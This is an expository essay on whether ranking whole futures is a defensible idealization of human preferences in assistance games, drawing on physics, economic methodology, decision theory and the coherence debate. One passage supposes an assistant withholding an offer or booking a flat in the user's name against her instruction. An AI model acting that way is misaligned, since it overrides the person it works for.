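# Whole-future preference rankings as an idealization in assistance games

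## What is a ranking of whole futures, and where do assistance games use it?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that share a goal. Only the person knows the goal at the start, and the machine has to infer it from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Russell has since built on it to propose that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that are unsure what people want and have to find out. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for such machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour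 is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses the word "preferences" broadly. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) equates our objectives with "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, preferences cover everything a person might care about, "arbitrarily far into the future". The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), his research centre at Berkeley, describes the same thing in less technical terms, giving the machine's objective as helping people to realise "the future we prefer" (CHAI, 2022).

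Assistance games rank whole futures because everyday requests leave out almost everything a person cares about. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell described a passenger who asks a self-driving car to take her to the airport, then gets a call from the hospital saying that her child has been run over. She no longer wants to go to the airport, but a car with "reach the airport" as its fixed objective cannot take that into account. Russell argued that her request was only a local piece of an "overall preference structure", and that the machine should serve the whole structure.

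Nobody has ranked all possible futures, so such a ranking is an odd foundation for an engineering programme. One reply is that the ranking is an idealization, an assumption that modellers know is false but keep because it makes a model easier to use or understand.

### Preferences, rankings and utilities

In an invented example, Ana is moving to a new city, and a software assistant reads listings for her, books viewings and recommends a flat. Two flats remain, at the same rent. The canal flat is quiet and fifty minutes from her office. The tram flat is above a busy stop, fifteen minutes from her office. Ana is choosing between two flats, but each could lead to a vast number of futures, with different neighbours, jobs, illnesses and friendships. If only ten yes-or-no matters came up each year and she stayed for ten years, one flat could lead to 2¹⁰⁰ courses of events, roughly a 1 followed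 by thirty zeros, even ignoring everything after she moves out.

According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum summary of Russell's book, he uses "preference" as economists do, to mean whatever a person would rather choose from a set of options, whether or not the choice makes them happy. A whole-future ranking orders every possible complete course of events from best to worst by one person's preferences. The ranking is complete if, for any two futures, Ana prefers one or considers them equally good, so she can never find two futures impossible to compare. It is transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Without transitivity, her preferences could run in a circle, and no list from best to worst could record them.

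Ana never gets to pick a future outright, of course. She picks a flat and chance does much of the rest. This is why Russell's definition covers lotteries, meaning sets of possible futures with a probability attached to each. Lotteries add something that a bare order lacks. Say that only three futures are possible:

- In the best, Ana takes the canal flat and her office stays where it is.
- In the middle one, she takes the tram flat.
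- In the worst, she takes the canal flat and her office moves to the far side of the city.

The assistant cannot tell from that order alone which flat it should recommend. Suppose Ana would be equally content with the middle future for certain and with a gamble that has a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. If the worst future scores 0 and the best scores 1, the middle one scores 0.6. The canal flat is then the better choice if the office has more than a 60 per cent chance of staying where it is.

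Scores like these make up a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions chooses as though maximising the expected value of such a function. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third is that for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is equally good, as in Ana's case. The fourth is that adding the same chance of a third option to both sides of a comparison never reverses it. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so scores of 0, 0.6 and 1 represent the same preferences for Ana as scores of 10, 16 and 20.

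AI researchers seldom write down utilities for whole futures. They usually represent a future as a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and score it with a reward function, which gives a number to each single step. The value of the trajectory is then the sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ at the next, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count.

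Scoring a future by adding up its steps limits which preferences a model can represent. Suppose Ana will have one good year in her flat, worth 10, and one poor year, worth 4. With γ at 1, the order of the years makes no difference, since the total is always 14. With γ at 0.9, the total is 13.6 if the good year comes first and 13 if the poor year does. If Ana would rather see things get better than get worse, no permitted value of γ can represent her preference. A modeller can fix this by enlarging the state to record the past and letting each year's score depend on the year before, but the state soon has to include Ana's whole history. Russell's slides for a talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list "inconsistent, non-additive, memory-laden preferences" among the features of real people that a machine would have to handle.

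### How the game works

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the formal definition. The game has a set of world states. A state might include which flats are still on the market and which ones Ana has seen. The person and the machine each have a set of actions, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and what both players do. The game also has a set of possible goals, each with a label θ (theta). The reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, the person's action, the machine's action and θ. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person observes θ. The definition also includes a discount factor and a starting probability distribution over states and goals, which supplies the machine's prior, its beliefs about θ before it sees the person act.

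The person and the machine take turns. After the person acts, the machine observes the action, revises its probability for each θ, and then acts. Suppose Ana's assistant starts with a 50 per cent probability that quiet matters most to her and a 50 per cent probability that a short commute does. Ana asks to view the canal flat first. In the assistant's model, the chance of that request is 80 per cent if she cares most about quiet and 30 per cent if she cares most about the commute. By Bayes' rule, the probability that quiet matters most rises from 50 per cent to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73 per cent.

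Those figures of 80 and 30 depend on how Ana generally behaves, and she may behave differently once she knows that the assistant is learning from her. If she picks her first viewing to send a clear signal, the figures might be 95 and 5, and the same request would raise the probability to 95 per cent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* treats this dependence on the person's entire strategy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. It also separates them from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function by watching someone who takes no account of being watched.

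Russell notes that if the machine is uncertain about θ and can never learn more about it, its problem is equivalent to one with a single definite objective, the average over its beliefs. The equivalence fails when further evidence can arrive, because asking, waiting, or letting the person intervene can then be worthwhile. This is the source of the well-known result about machines that accept being switched off.

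### The definition, the model and the machine

Three different things go by the name of "the person's objective" in this literature, and arguments about whole futures tend to slide between them.

Assistance games can be described at three levels. The first is the definition of human preferences as preferences among lotteries over complete futures. This definition fixes what would count as the machine succeeding, and nobody proposes to compute it. The second is the formal model, where θ usually picks out a reward function and the machine maximises a sum of rewards. The third is the built system, which is software that estimates some of this and acts on the estimate. Even within *If We Succeed*, the description of preferences changes. Russell writes of a utility function "on states" when he introduces von Neumann and Morgenstern, of complete futures when he defines human objectives, and of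 a reward function when he gets to the game.

Models are often much simpler than the definition. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the reward, a number between 0 and 1, depends only on the two players' actions in the current round and on the current θ, which may change between rounds. No state carries over from one round to the next. With four actions for Ana, five for her assistant and three possible preferences, her entire objective would be a table of sixty numbers. The paper analyzes a form of regret, the value the two players jointly lose by choosing an option instead of the best one available.

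Other versions change what the person knows or how they communicate. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the person sends the machine a message consisting of a set of choices among acts in one decision problem. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions for that problem and updates it on the message. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the assumption that the person knows the reward function. The person learns it by trying options and receiving rewards, while the machine sees which options the person tries but not the rewards. They found, to their surprise, that a person who does better alone does not necessarily do better with help, because a worse solo strategy can convey more about the rewards.

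None of these models contains a ranking of complete futures. This is not a flaw in the mathematics, but it means that a theorem about summed rewards, or about a table of sixty numbers, needs a further argument before it applies to the ranking Russell defined.

There is another gap between the model and the built system. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that designing a system today as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own, because current inference methods could not track the uncertainty needed for truly advanced systems. He did expect short-term benefits. He also worried about missing features, which are aspects of the world that matter to people but are absent from the machine's representation. In his example, Facebook measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

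On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a bug in which a detail that is harmless in the definition made a program fail. Adding a constant to every score in a reward function doesn't change what the person prefers, so the constant can't be inferred from observed choices, and his inference procedure filled it in arbitrarily. He then tried cautious planning, in which the robot picks the option whose worst score across the candidate reward functions is highest. The arbitrary constants made it fail completely, and he took a long time to find out why.

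Ana's choice of flat shows the same fault. One candidate reward function scores the canal flat 4 and the tram flat 1; another scores them 2 and 3. The worst scores are 2 for the canal flat and 1 for the tram flat, so the cautious choice is the canal flat. Adding 10 to both scores in the first candidate changes the worst scores to 2 and 3, which switches the recommendation to the tram flat, though nothing about Ana has changed. The repair was to choose a reference point on which all the candidates had to agree, and that choice determined what the robot did when it was very unsure.

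### The defence in two claims

With these things kept apart, the defence of the whole-future definition comes down to two claims.

The first claim is that the ranking is an as-if device. An as-if model treats a system as though it followed a rule, whether or not it does. Ana has not compared 2¹⁰⁰ futures and never will, but it may still be useful to define good assistance as though she had. The second claim is that an assistant needs only part of the ranking. To recommend a flat, it needs information about how Ana trades quiet against travelling time, how likely her office is to move, and perhaps little else.

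Someone can accept one of these claims without the other. They could hold that Ana really has a full ranking in her dispositions, but that most of it is irrelevant to choosing a flat. Someone else could accept the ranking as a convenient fiction and doubt that the relevant part is small.

Hadfield-Menell comes nearest to stating both claims. He told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. Asked about the assumption that the person observes θ at the start, he answered, "Like all models, it's wrong but perhaps useful." That is close to the first claim, but he was conceding a point about what the person knows, which leaves open whether there is a θ to know. He then offered two readings of θ. It could be something like a moral philosopher's welfare function, which stays fixed but may have a very complicated connection to behaviour. Or it could be how someone feels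 from day to day, in which case the usual assumptions about behaviour are more reasonable, but the assumption that θ never changes is wrong.

He was more direct about the second claim. People have to think to work out what they want, and thinking takes time and effort, so the best solution to an assistance game "does not involve fully identifying the person's utility function", even where that is possible. He also pointed out that a machine which can only design computer chips has no reason to learn about the rest of a person's life, because information is worth gathering only when it bears on something the machine can do. This limit follows from the game's mathematics and needs no special rule. It also applies to Ana's assistant, which can only deal with flats.

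In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell said that a human being's real decision problem is which commands to send to some 600 muscles so as to do best until the heat death of the universe, and that this is "completely and utterly impossible to figure out". He said people get by because their existing commitments shrink the problem to what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, a simplified problem that leaves out most of what could matter. This fits the second claim, but Russell's view is harder to classify because he was explaining how people decide and how a machine should read their behaviour, not how little an assistant needs to know.

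His language fits the as-if reading less well. In the same interview, he said that the person has the overall preference structure "internally". He also described himself as "genuinely uncertain about my own preference structure" because he has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. It is hard to see how he could be uncertain about the structure if it were only a fiction. But he may mean only that he would react one way or the other on tasting durian, which an as-if reading can accommodate. Russell also uses as-if language when he summarises von Neumann and Morgenstern, writing that a rational agent "can be viewed as having" a utility function.

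In these essays and interviews, neither of them combines the two claims into a defence of the whole-future definition. The defence here is reconstructed from their remarks, and Russell might well reject half of it. It has to answer the objections that there are too many futures for anyone to compare, that real preferences have gaps, that Ana may want different things when she is living in the flat ten years from now than when she signs the lease, and that sensible people may treat risk in ways that no expected utility can represent.

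## When is an idealization acceptable in physics and economics?

According to all of these objections, the ranking misdescribes real people. Someone who defends it as an as-if device can agree, but reply that physicists and economists routinely keep false assumptions in their models. Whether that is a good reply depends on what makes those assumptions acceptable.

### Leaving out friction

A block sits on a slope of 30 degrees. Gravity alone would accelerate it down the slope at g sin 30°, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Friction takes some of that away. How much depends on μ (mu), the coefficient of friction, which measures how strongly the two surfaces grip each other. While the block slides down, its acceleration is

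g(sin 30° − μ cos 30°)

Textbooks often start by setting μ to zero, which gives an acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. On a very slippery surface, with μ at 0.01, the full formula gives about 4.82, so ignoring friction causes an error of about 1.7 per cent of the frictionless value. With μ at 0.6, the frictionless model is useless because it still predicts an acceleration of 4.9, while a real block placed there at rest does not slide.

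Anyone can work out the error in advance, as a share of the frictionless value, by dividing μ by the tangent of the slope's angle. An engineer who accepts an error of 5 per cent on a 30-degree slope can ignore friction up to a μ of about 0.029. The angle matters as much as the surface. With μ at 0.01, the error is 11 per cent on a 5-degree slope and 57 per cent on a 1-degree slope.

So a good idealization has a known range within which the error is tolerable, and a known correction for use outside it. The correction also has limits. With μ at 0.6, it gives an acceleration of about −0.2, which is right for a block already sliding down and slowing, but wrong for a block at rest, which stays still rather than accelerating up the slope.

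To defend the whole-future ranking in the same way, a designer would need a counterpart to μ. This would be a measure of how far Ana's real preferences depart from a complete ranking, together with a rule for estimating how much error that departure causes in the assistant's recommendations.

### Friedman's billiard player

Economists have had to defend stranger assumptions than the absence of friction, such as that businesses know their cost and demand curves exactly and set output to maximise profit. The best-known defence is Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), which starts with the formula for the distance a body falls in a vacuum, s = ½gt². The formula also works for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. It is wildly wrong for a feather. Friedman thought we should ask whether the predictions are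 accurate enough for the purpose, given the accuracy of rival theories and the resources needed to use a better one, and that it was foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero.

Friedman then gives the example of an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of colliding balls, judges every angle exactly and calculates instantly, although he does none of this. Friedman trusts the hypothesis because a player who couldn't reach much the same results by some means would not be an expert. He argues that businesses likewise behave as if they solved the economist's equations.

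The argument applied to Ana would be that she chooses as if she had ranked all 2¹⁰⁰ futures, and that the lack of an actual ranking is no objection.

But the billiard player has practised, and he sees every miss. Ana may have rented four flats in her life, and she never finds out how things would have gone in the flats she turned down. In Friedman's other well-known example, leaves lie around a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight, and the mechanism is that leaves grow better where there is more sun. No comparable mechanism makes Ana's choices fit a ranking of futures that she will never live through or even imagine.

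Economists sometimes explain why firms would maximise profit by arguing that competition drives out those that don't. Herbert Simon replied at a 1962 meeting of the American Economic Association that nobody has observed whether real firms are at the profit-maximising position, since an observer is no better able than the firm to work out where that is. Ana's case has the same difficulty, because an observer would already need her ranking to check whether she chose the flat it puts higher.

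Friedman is famous for saying that significant theories have wildly unrealistic assumptions. In the same essay, he also says the important problem is to specify the circumstances in which a formula works, or how large its error is in different circumstances, and he counts that specification as part of the hypothesis. By that standard, "people act as if they ranked whole futures" is an incomplete hypothesis until someone specifies which people and decisions it covers and how large its error is.

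### What kind of assumption is the ranking?

*'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (Musgrave, 1981) traces Friedman's position to a failure to distinguish three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the thing under study. A domain assumption specifies where a theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the development of a theory. "There is no friction" could mean that friction has too little effect to matter, that the theory applies only to frictionless surfaces, or that the theory is first developed without friction, which is added later.

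If "the person has a complete ranking of futures" is a domain assumption, assistance games apply only to people who have such a ranking, and nobody does. A designer could narrow the claim to decisions on which people have settled preferences, such as which milk to buy, but that would exclude most of what Russell wanted the definition to cover.

The negligibility reading is more promising because a designer can sometimes check it. Suppose Ana would accept a longer journey for a quiet flat, but any limit from 20 to 30 extra minutes each way seems equally reasonable to her. The canal flat adds 35 minutes, so the assistant should recommend the tram flat whichever limit it assumes. If the canal flat added only 25 minutes, the recommendation would depend on a figure the assistant had made up. In this case, the assistant can tell whether the gap in Ana's preferences matters because the gap has a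 size, as friction does.

The heuristic reading fits much of the research. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell says he thinks researchers can prove "under certain assumptions" that when machines solve an assistance game, people will be happy with the result. Researchers can start with a person who has a complete objective and knows it, then relax those assumptions one at a time. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped the assumption that the person knows the objective, and their surprising result about people who do better alone is a reason not to assume that results from the simple case will carry over.

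Philosophers of science have also asked whether a modeller means to put the missing detail back. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg observed that philosophers had not agreed on what idealization is or what justifies it. In *Idealization* (2014), Elliott-Graves and Weisberg distinguish three types (Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models) and hold that each needs its own justification.

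A Galilean idealization, a type described by the philosopher Ernan McMullin in 1985, is a distortion that makes a problem easier to solve for the time being. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* summarises his view that scientists may use such a distortion as long as they could, at least in principle, replace it as their science progresses. For example, a physicist who starts with a frictionless pendulum can later add terms for friction and air resistance.

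It is less clear what designers would add to a whole-future ranking to correct it. They could replace it with a partial ranking that has gaps, a separate ranking for each time in Ana's life, or the preferences she would have after careful thought, and these replacements could lead to different recommendations. A deeper difficulty is that the ranking's error may have no definite size. The frictionless model gives 4.9 where the true value is 4.82, so it is about 2 per cent too high. But if Ana neither prefers one of two futures nor considers them equally good, there is no true utility to compare with a model's figure of 0.6.

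Putting detail back into a model is hard even when everyone agrees on what is missing. *Deidealization: No Easy Reversals* describes the task as both habitual and challenging in economics, because policy makers and citizens expect something from the models. But a defender of the ranking may not need a full correction. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use examples from physics to argue that philosophers have set too strict a standard. On their account, scientists can check an idealization against something more realistic without replacing every false part with the truth. The test with 20 and 30 minutes is a modest check of this sort. It compares a single invented trade-off with a range closer to Ana's actual state of mind, without requiring a complete theory of what she wants.

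Minimalist idealizations are meant to be permanent. The modeller keeps only the factors that make a difference to what is being explained. Biologists, for example, explain some traits with models that include only natural selection, leaving out migration and the random changes known as drift. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* reports one view that leaving such factors out is harmless when including them would hardly change the predictions.

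This probably best describes the ranking's role in the theory of assistance games. To study why a machine might let a person switch it off, theorists give the person a definite goal so that they can isolate the effect of the machine's uncertainty about it. For that purpose, it may not matter that no real person's goal is so definite. But it can matter a great deal when an assistant is choosing between flats, as the case of the 25 extra minutes showed, so a good reason for omitting gaps in a person's preferences from the explanation is not a good reason for omitting them from the product.

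In multiple-models idealization, researchers use several models that contradict one another, each for a different purpose. They could keep both of Hadfield-Menell's readings of θ, as a fixed welfare function and as how someone feels from day to day, and use whichever suits the problem. But an assistant that has to recommend one flat may get a different answer from each reading.

### New uses and new policies

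Friedman inferred that if people want only accurate predictions of a certain kind from a theory, nothing else about it is worth examining. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, grants the premise for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. He compares judging a theory to buying a used car. A buyer may care only about how the car drives, but a road test covers a tiny part of the driving it will do, so a mechanic who looks at the engine can still tell the buyer something useful. Inspection matters most when the car breaks down or the owner plans to use it in a new way.

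Friedman's defenders can reply that a long record of success makes it less necessary to inspect a theory's assumptions. Hausman accepts this up to a point. If a friend's old Mustang has run for seven years without trouble, he grants, the buyer has less need of a mechanic. He also accepts that some faults are irrelevant, like a broken air conditioner in Alaska. Friedman allowed that a theory's success with one class of phenomena gives some confidence that it will succeed with another, depending on how closely the two are related.

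How well this reply works for an assistant depends on what people ask it to do. Suppose Ana's assistant has correctly predicted which flats she would want to view in 48 cases out of 50, and she then asks it whether she should move abroad to look after her father. A designer who looked inside might find that the assistant scores each year separately and adds up the scores. This is harmless for a one-year lease, but the assistant could badly misjudge a decision where the value of later years depends on earlier ones. The designer could not have learned this from the 48 correct predictions. People want general-purpose assistants so that they can put them to new uses, and Hausman's objection is strongest for those uses.

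Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models with excellent records can fail when policy changes, even if their subject matter stays the same. People's rules for making decisions depend on their circumstances, so a new policy changes the regularities that economists fitted under the old one. For example, economists had found that low unemployment went with high inflation, a relationship called the Phillips curve. It seemed to let governments reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But when a government tries to exploit the relationship, people's expectations about inflation change how they set wages and prices, so the relationship shifts. Economists using standard models built in the late 1960s failed to predict the effects of the large deficits and rapid money growth of the 1970s.

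In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, Friedman attacked the Phillips curve for neglecting expectations. Picchio argues in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered* that opponents could have used Friedman's own methodological rules against him.

Giving Ana an assistant is a change of policy in her life. When she was searching alone, she ignored every flat more than 40 minutes from work because she didn't have time to read all the listings. A model fitted to her searches would learn that rule and predict her behaviour very well. Once the assistant reads the listings for her, the reason for the rule is gone. An assistant that still applied it would never show her the canal flat, and she might never learn that it existed.

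The Lucas critique can also support the defence. Its usual lesson is that economists should model what stays the same when policy changes, including people's tastes, and use that to predict how behaviour will change. A preference ranking is meant to stay the same in this way. Ana's 40-minute rule disappears when the assistant arrives, but the trade-off between quiet and travelling time behind it may remain. This is a good reason to prefer assistance games to systems that only copy what people do. But it assumes that her preferences also stay the same, and an assistant that chooses where she lives will affect what she gets used to and comes to like.

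### Predicting and maximising

Physicists use the frictionless slope to predict what a block will do. The model has no influence on the block, so when the prediction is wrong, the block stays where it is and the physicist sees the mistake. In an assistance game, the machine also uses the person's preferences to make predictions, such as how likely Ana would be to ask for a viewing if she cared most about quiet. The main difference is that the machine then tries to maximise those same preferences.

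Suppose a model wrongly predicts that Ana would prefer the canal flat. A researcher who only wants to predict her choice sees her sign for the tram flat and corrects the model. An assistant with the same model recommends the canal flat, and Ana trusts it and moves in. Her choice then matches the prediction, partly because of the recommendation, and evidence of the mistake may not appear for months, if ever. The assistant also looks for the option with the highest score, so it can select one that the model overrates, and this problem gets worse as the search widens.

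Engineers use idealized physics to act as well as to predict, but their aims are separate from the physical model. An engineer who designs a parcel chute with the frictionless model may find that parcels stick halfway. She knows this is a failure because she wanted the parcels to reach the bottom, and that aim was not part of the model. In an assistance game, the aim itself is idealized. If the ranking is wrong, the assistant's measure of success is wrong in the same way.

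Russell's scheme partly answers this, because the assistant is uncertain about the ranking and so can treat Ana's complaints about the long journey as evidence and change course. Her complaints give it an outside check, as the stuck parcels did for the engineer. The check works only if Ana notices that something is wrong and the assistant considers some hypothesis that fits her complaint. The assistant also learns nothing from the check when she has no settled preference to discover.

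Friedman restricted his argument to positive economics, which deals with what is, and separated it from normative economics, which deals with what ought to be. He thought that every policy conclusion depends on predictions, but also that two people can agree on all the consequences of a law and still disagree about whether to pass it. Accurate predictions of Ana's behaviour would therefore leave open whether an assistant should aim at the ranking that best predicts it.

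### An ideal to measure against

Some unrealistic assumptions in economics and philosophy serve purposes other than prediction. Nurmi argues in *F-Twist, Rationality and Political Institutions* that such assumptions play a normative role when political scientists use social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences, to evaluate institutions. For instance, if a voting rule gives absurd results even when every voter has a consistent ranking of the candidates, that counts against the rule, whether or not real voters have such rankings.

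A normative idealization of this kind is a standard for judging how well something does. People can use it without supposing that anything meets it or that they should build things modeled on it. The *Decision Theory FAQ* similarly distinguishes normative theory, about what an ideal agent would choose, descriptive theory, about what people actually choose, and prescriptive theory, about how to help real agents come closer to the ideal.

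Russell worked on a version of this problem long before assistance games. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that perfect rationality was an inadequate foundation for AI. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, but computing the best choice takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Researchers had instead studied programs that would eventually reach the right answer, but a chess program of that kind may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose its move.

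Russell and his co-author proposed bounded optimality as the alternative, looking for the best program instead of the best action, as others had. Simon had already called for a theory of rationality suited to agents with limited information and computing power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. The bounded-optimal program is the one that does best in a given environment, out of all the programs a given machine can run. Russell (2017) explained in *Defining Intelligence* that he wanted a definition certain to have a solution. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group, must do better than the rest.

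Consider two programs for Ana's assistant:

- The thorough program reads all 400 new listings closely and finds a flat worth 100 on Ana's scale. It takes three days, and by then there is only a 20 per cent chance that the flat is still free.
- The quick program skims the headlines, reads twenty listings closely and finds a flat worth 90 within an hour, with an 80 per cent chance that it is still free.

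If losing a flat counts as 0, the thorough program has an expected value of 20 and the quick one has 72, so the quick program is the bounded-optimal one of the two. A perfectly rational assistant would pick the 100-point flat at once, but no program can do that. Ana's scale is needed only to compare the programs, and neither program has to contain a ranking of whole futures.

This is the best model for defending the whole-future ranking. The ranking would set the standard for a good assistant, and designers would look for the program that best meets it on real machines. Russell and Subramanian also warned against using an ideal as a blueprint. They suspected, though they called this unproven, that simple designs built to reach the right answer eventually are poor starting points for finding the best program a real machine can run. Similarly, a scaled-down machine for ranking futures may be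 a poor starting point for an assistant. A program that asks good questions and leaves Ana room to change her mind might lead to futures she ranks higher, while representing almost none of her ranking.

But bounded optimality drops only the assumption that the machine has unlimited computing power. It still assumes a utility function to score the results, which is the assumption in dispute in an assistance game. Suppose the quick program tends to find quieter flats, another program finds ones closer to work, and Ana cannot compare the results. Then neither program is the best, and the definition no longer guarantees a solution, as Russell wanted it to. A weaker standard requires only that Ana prefer no other program's results to those of the chosen program. At least one program in any finite set meets this standard, as long as her preferences do not run in a circle. Designers could aim for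 such a program without inventing preferences for Ana.

The analogy therefore shows only that designers may judge an assistant by a ranking that nobody holds, provided they can say where the gaps affect the verdict. It does not show that this is the right ranking to use for Ana. Physicists accept the frictionless slope because it predicts how blocks move, but even if a ranking predicted all of Ana's viewings, designers would still need a further reason to make an assistant follow it. Decision theorists usually look for that reason in representation theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

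## Does an as-if ranking tell us what a person wants?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about how a theorist can represent a person's preferences. "Ana has a whole-future ranking" could mean at least three things, and which one is meant determines whether the theorem gives an assistant any reason to act on that representation.

Suppose Ana has turned down every flat more than 40 minutes from work. Then she views a flat by the canal on a sunny Sunday and tells her assistant to send the landlord an offer at once.

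On what we can call the attitude reading, Ana really has the preferences in the ranking, though she may never have put them into words. There is a fact about how much she minds a fifty-minute journey, and her earlier refusals and her Sunday message are evidence of it. The assistant may look into that fact, ask her about it and suspect some of her answers are wrong.

On the as-if reading, the ranking only summarises whatever Ana chooses, so her Sunday message can't go against it. If the message doesn't fit the assistant's current summary, the assistant should revise the summary (perhaps she likes quiet flats in good weather) and send the offer. This reading lets the assistant predict Ana's choices and carry out her instructions, but it gives no grounds for advising her against following them.

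On the reflective reading, the ranking is the one Ana would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought them through. This reading gives the assistant the most latitude. It could hold the offer back and remind her about the journey, because it expects her to favour the tram flat once she has thought about it. A bolder assistant might book the tram flat in her name.

AI researchers often don't say which of these readings they mean. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a "preference" can be a disposition to choose something, a liking for it or a judgement that it is better all things considered. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

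### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

If a person's preferences among lotteries meet the theorem's four conditions, there is a function u such that she prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(x)u(x) > Σ M(x)u(x)

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x. Apart from the choice of zero and unit, only one function does this.

The theorem lets theorists record a person's preferences compactly. With 1,000 outcomes, there are 499,500 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but the function covers all of them with 1,000 numbers.

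But the numbers come from the preferences. The tram flat's score of 0.6 only recorded which gamble Ana found equally good, so it can't also be her reason for judging the two equal. Telling her to maximise expected utility adds nothing if she meets the conditions, because she already does, and if she doesn't meet them, she has no such function to maximise.

People do break the conditions. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a well-known case that the economist Maurice Allais devised and Savage discussed. It has two choices:

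- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 has a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- Gamble 3 has an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Gamble 4 has a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Both otherwise pay nothing.

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $500,000 a utility of v, and winning $2,500,000 a utility of 1. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that v is greater than 0.1 + 0.89v, so 0.11v is greater than 0.1. Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means that 0.11v is less than 0.1. No value of v satisfies both, so no utility function over sums of money fits these people's preferences.

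A utility function over whole futures can easily fit these choices. A future in which someone wins nothing after turning down a guaranteed $500,000 is different from one in which she wins nothing after a gamble she would probably have lost anyway. Suppose the first has a utility of −5, the second stays at 0 and v is 0.8. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.8 and gamble 2 is worth 0.762, while gamble 3 is worth 0.088 and gamble 4 is worth 0.1, so choosing gambles 1 and 4 no longer conflicts with maximizing expected utility.

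This may be the right way to describe such people, since people do feel regret. But a modeller can explain away almost any apparent inconsistency in the same way. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who argued that whether someone has violated a principle of rationality depends on how theorists "cut up the world". Russell's definition makes the finest possible distinctions, because it counts two complete futures as different if they differ in any way.

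### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose Ana lives in the canal flat in January, moves to the tram flat in February and moves back in March, paying a removal firm each time. With two flats and three months, there are eight possible sequences. If we give her actual sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, she has maximised her utility. We could have done the same for any of the other seven if she had followed it instead.

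We can build an as-if ranking for any behavior by giving a utility of 1 to every history consistent with that behavior and 0 to all the rest. This works for someone who decides everything by tossing coins, and for a stone lying in a field.

Some people had argued that an advanced AI would be coherent, meaning that it would act as an expected-utility maximiser, and would therefore pursue goals in the world. In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a researcher at CHAI, argued that coherence by itself doesn't imply that an agent has goals in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

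Later discussion was mostly about what else the argument for goal-directed AI needs. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah's conclusion and noted that Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, agreed with Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In 2023, Adam Bales, a philosopher whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, criticised the related assumption that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

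Shah's argument is at least as damaging when the agent is a person a machine is trying to help. An assistant that adopted the 1-and-0 function as Ana's would gain nothing by helping her. Every history in which she reacted to events in her usual way would score 1, whether the assistant found her a good flat or lost her deposit.

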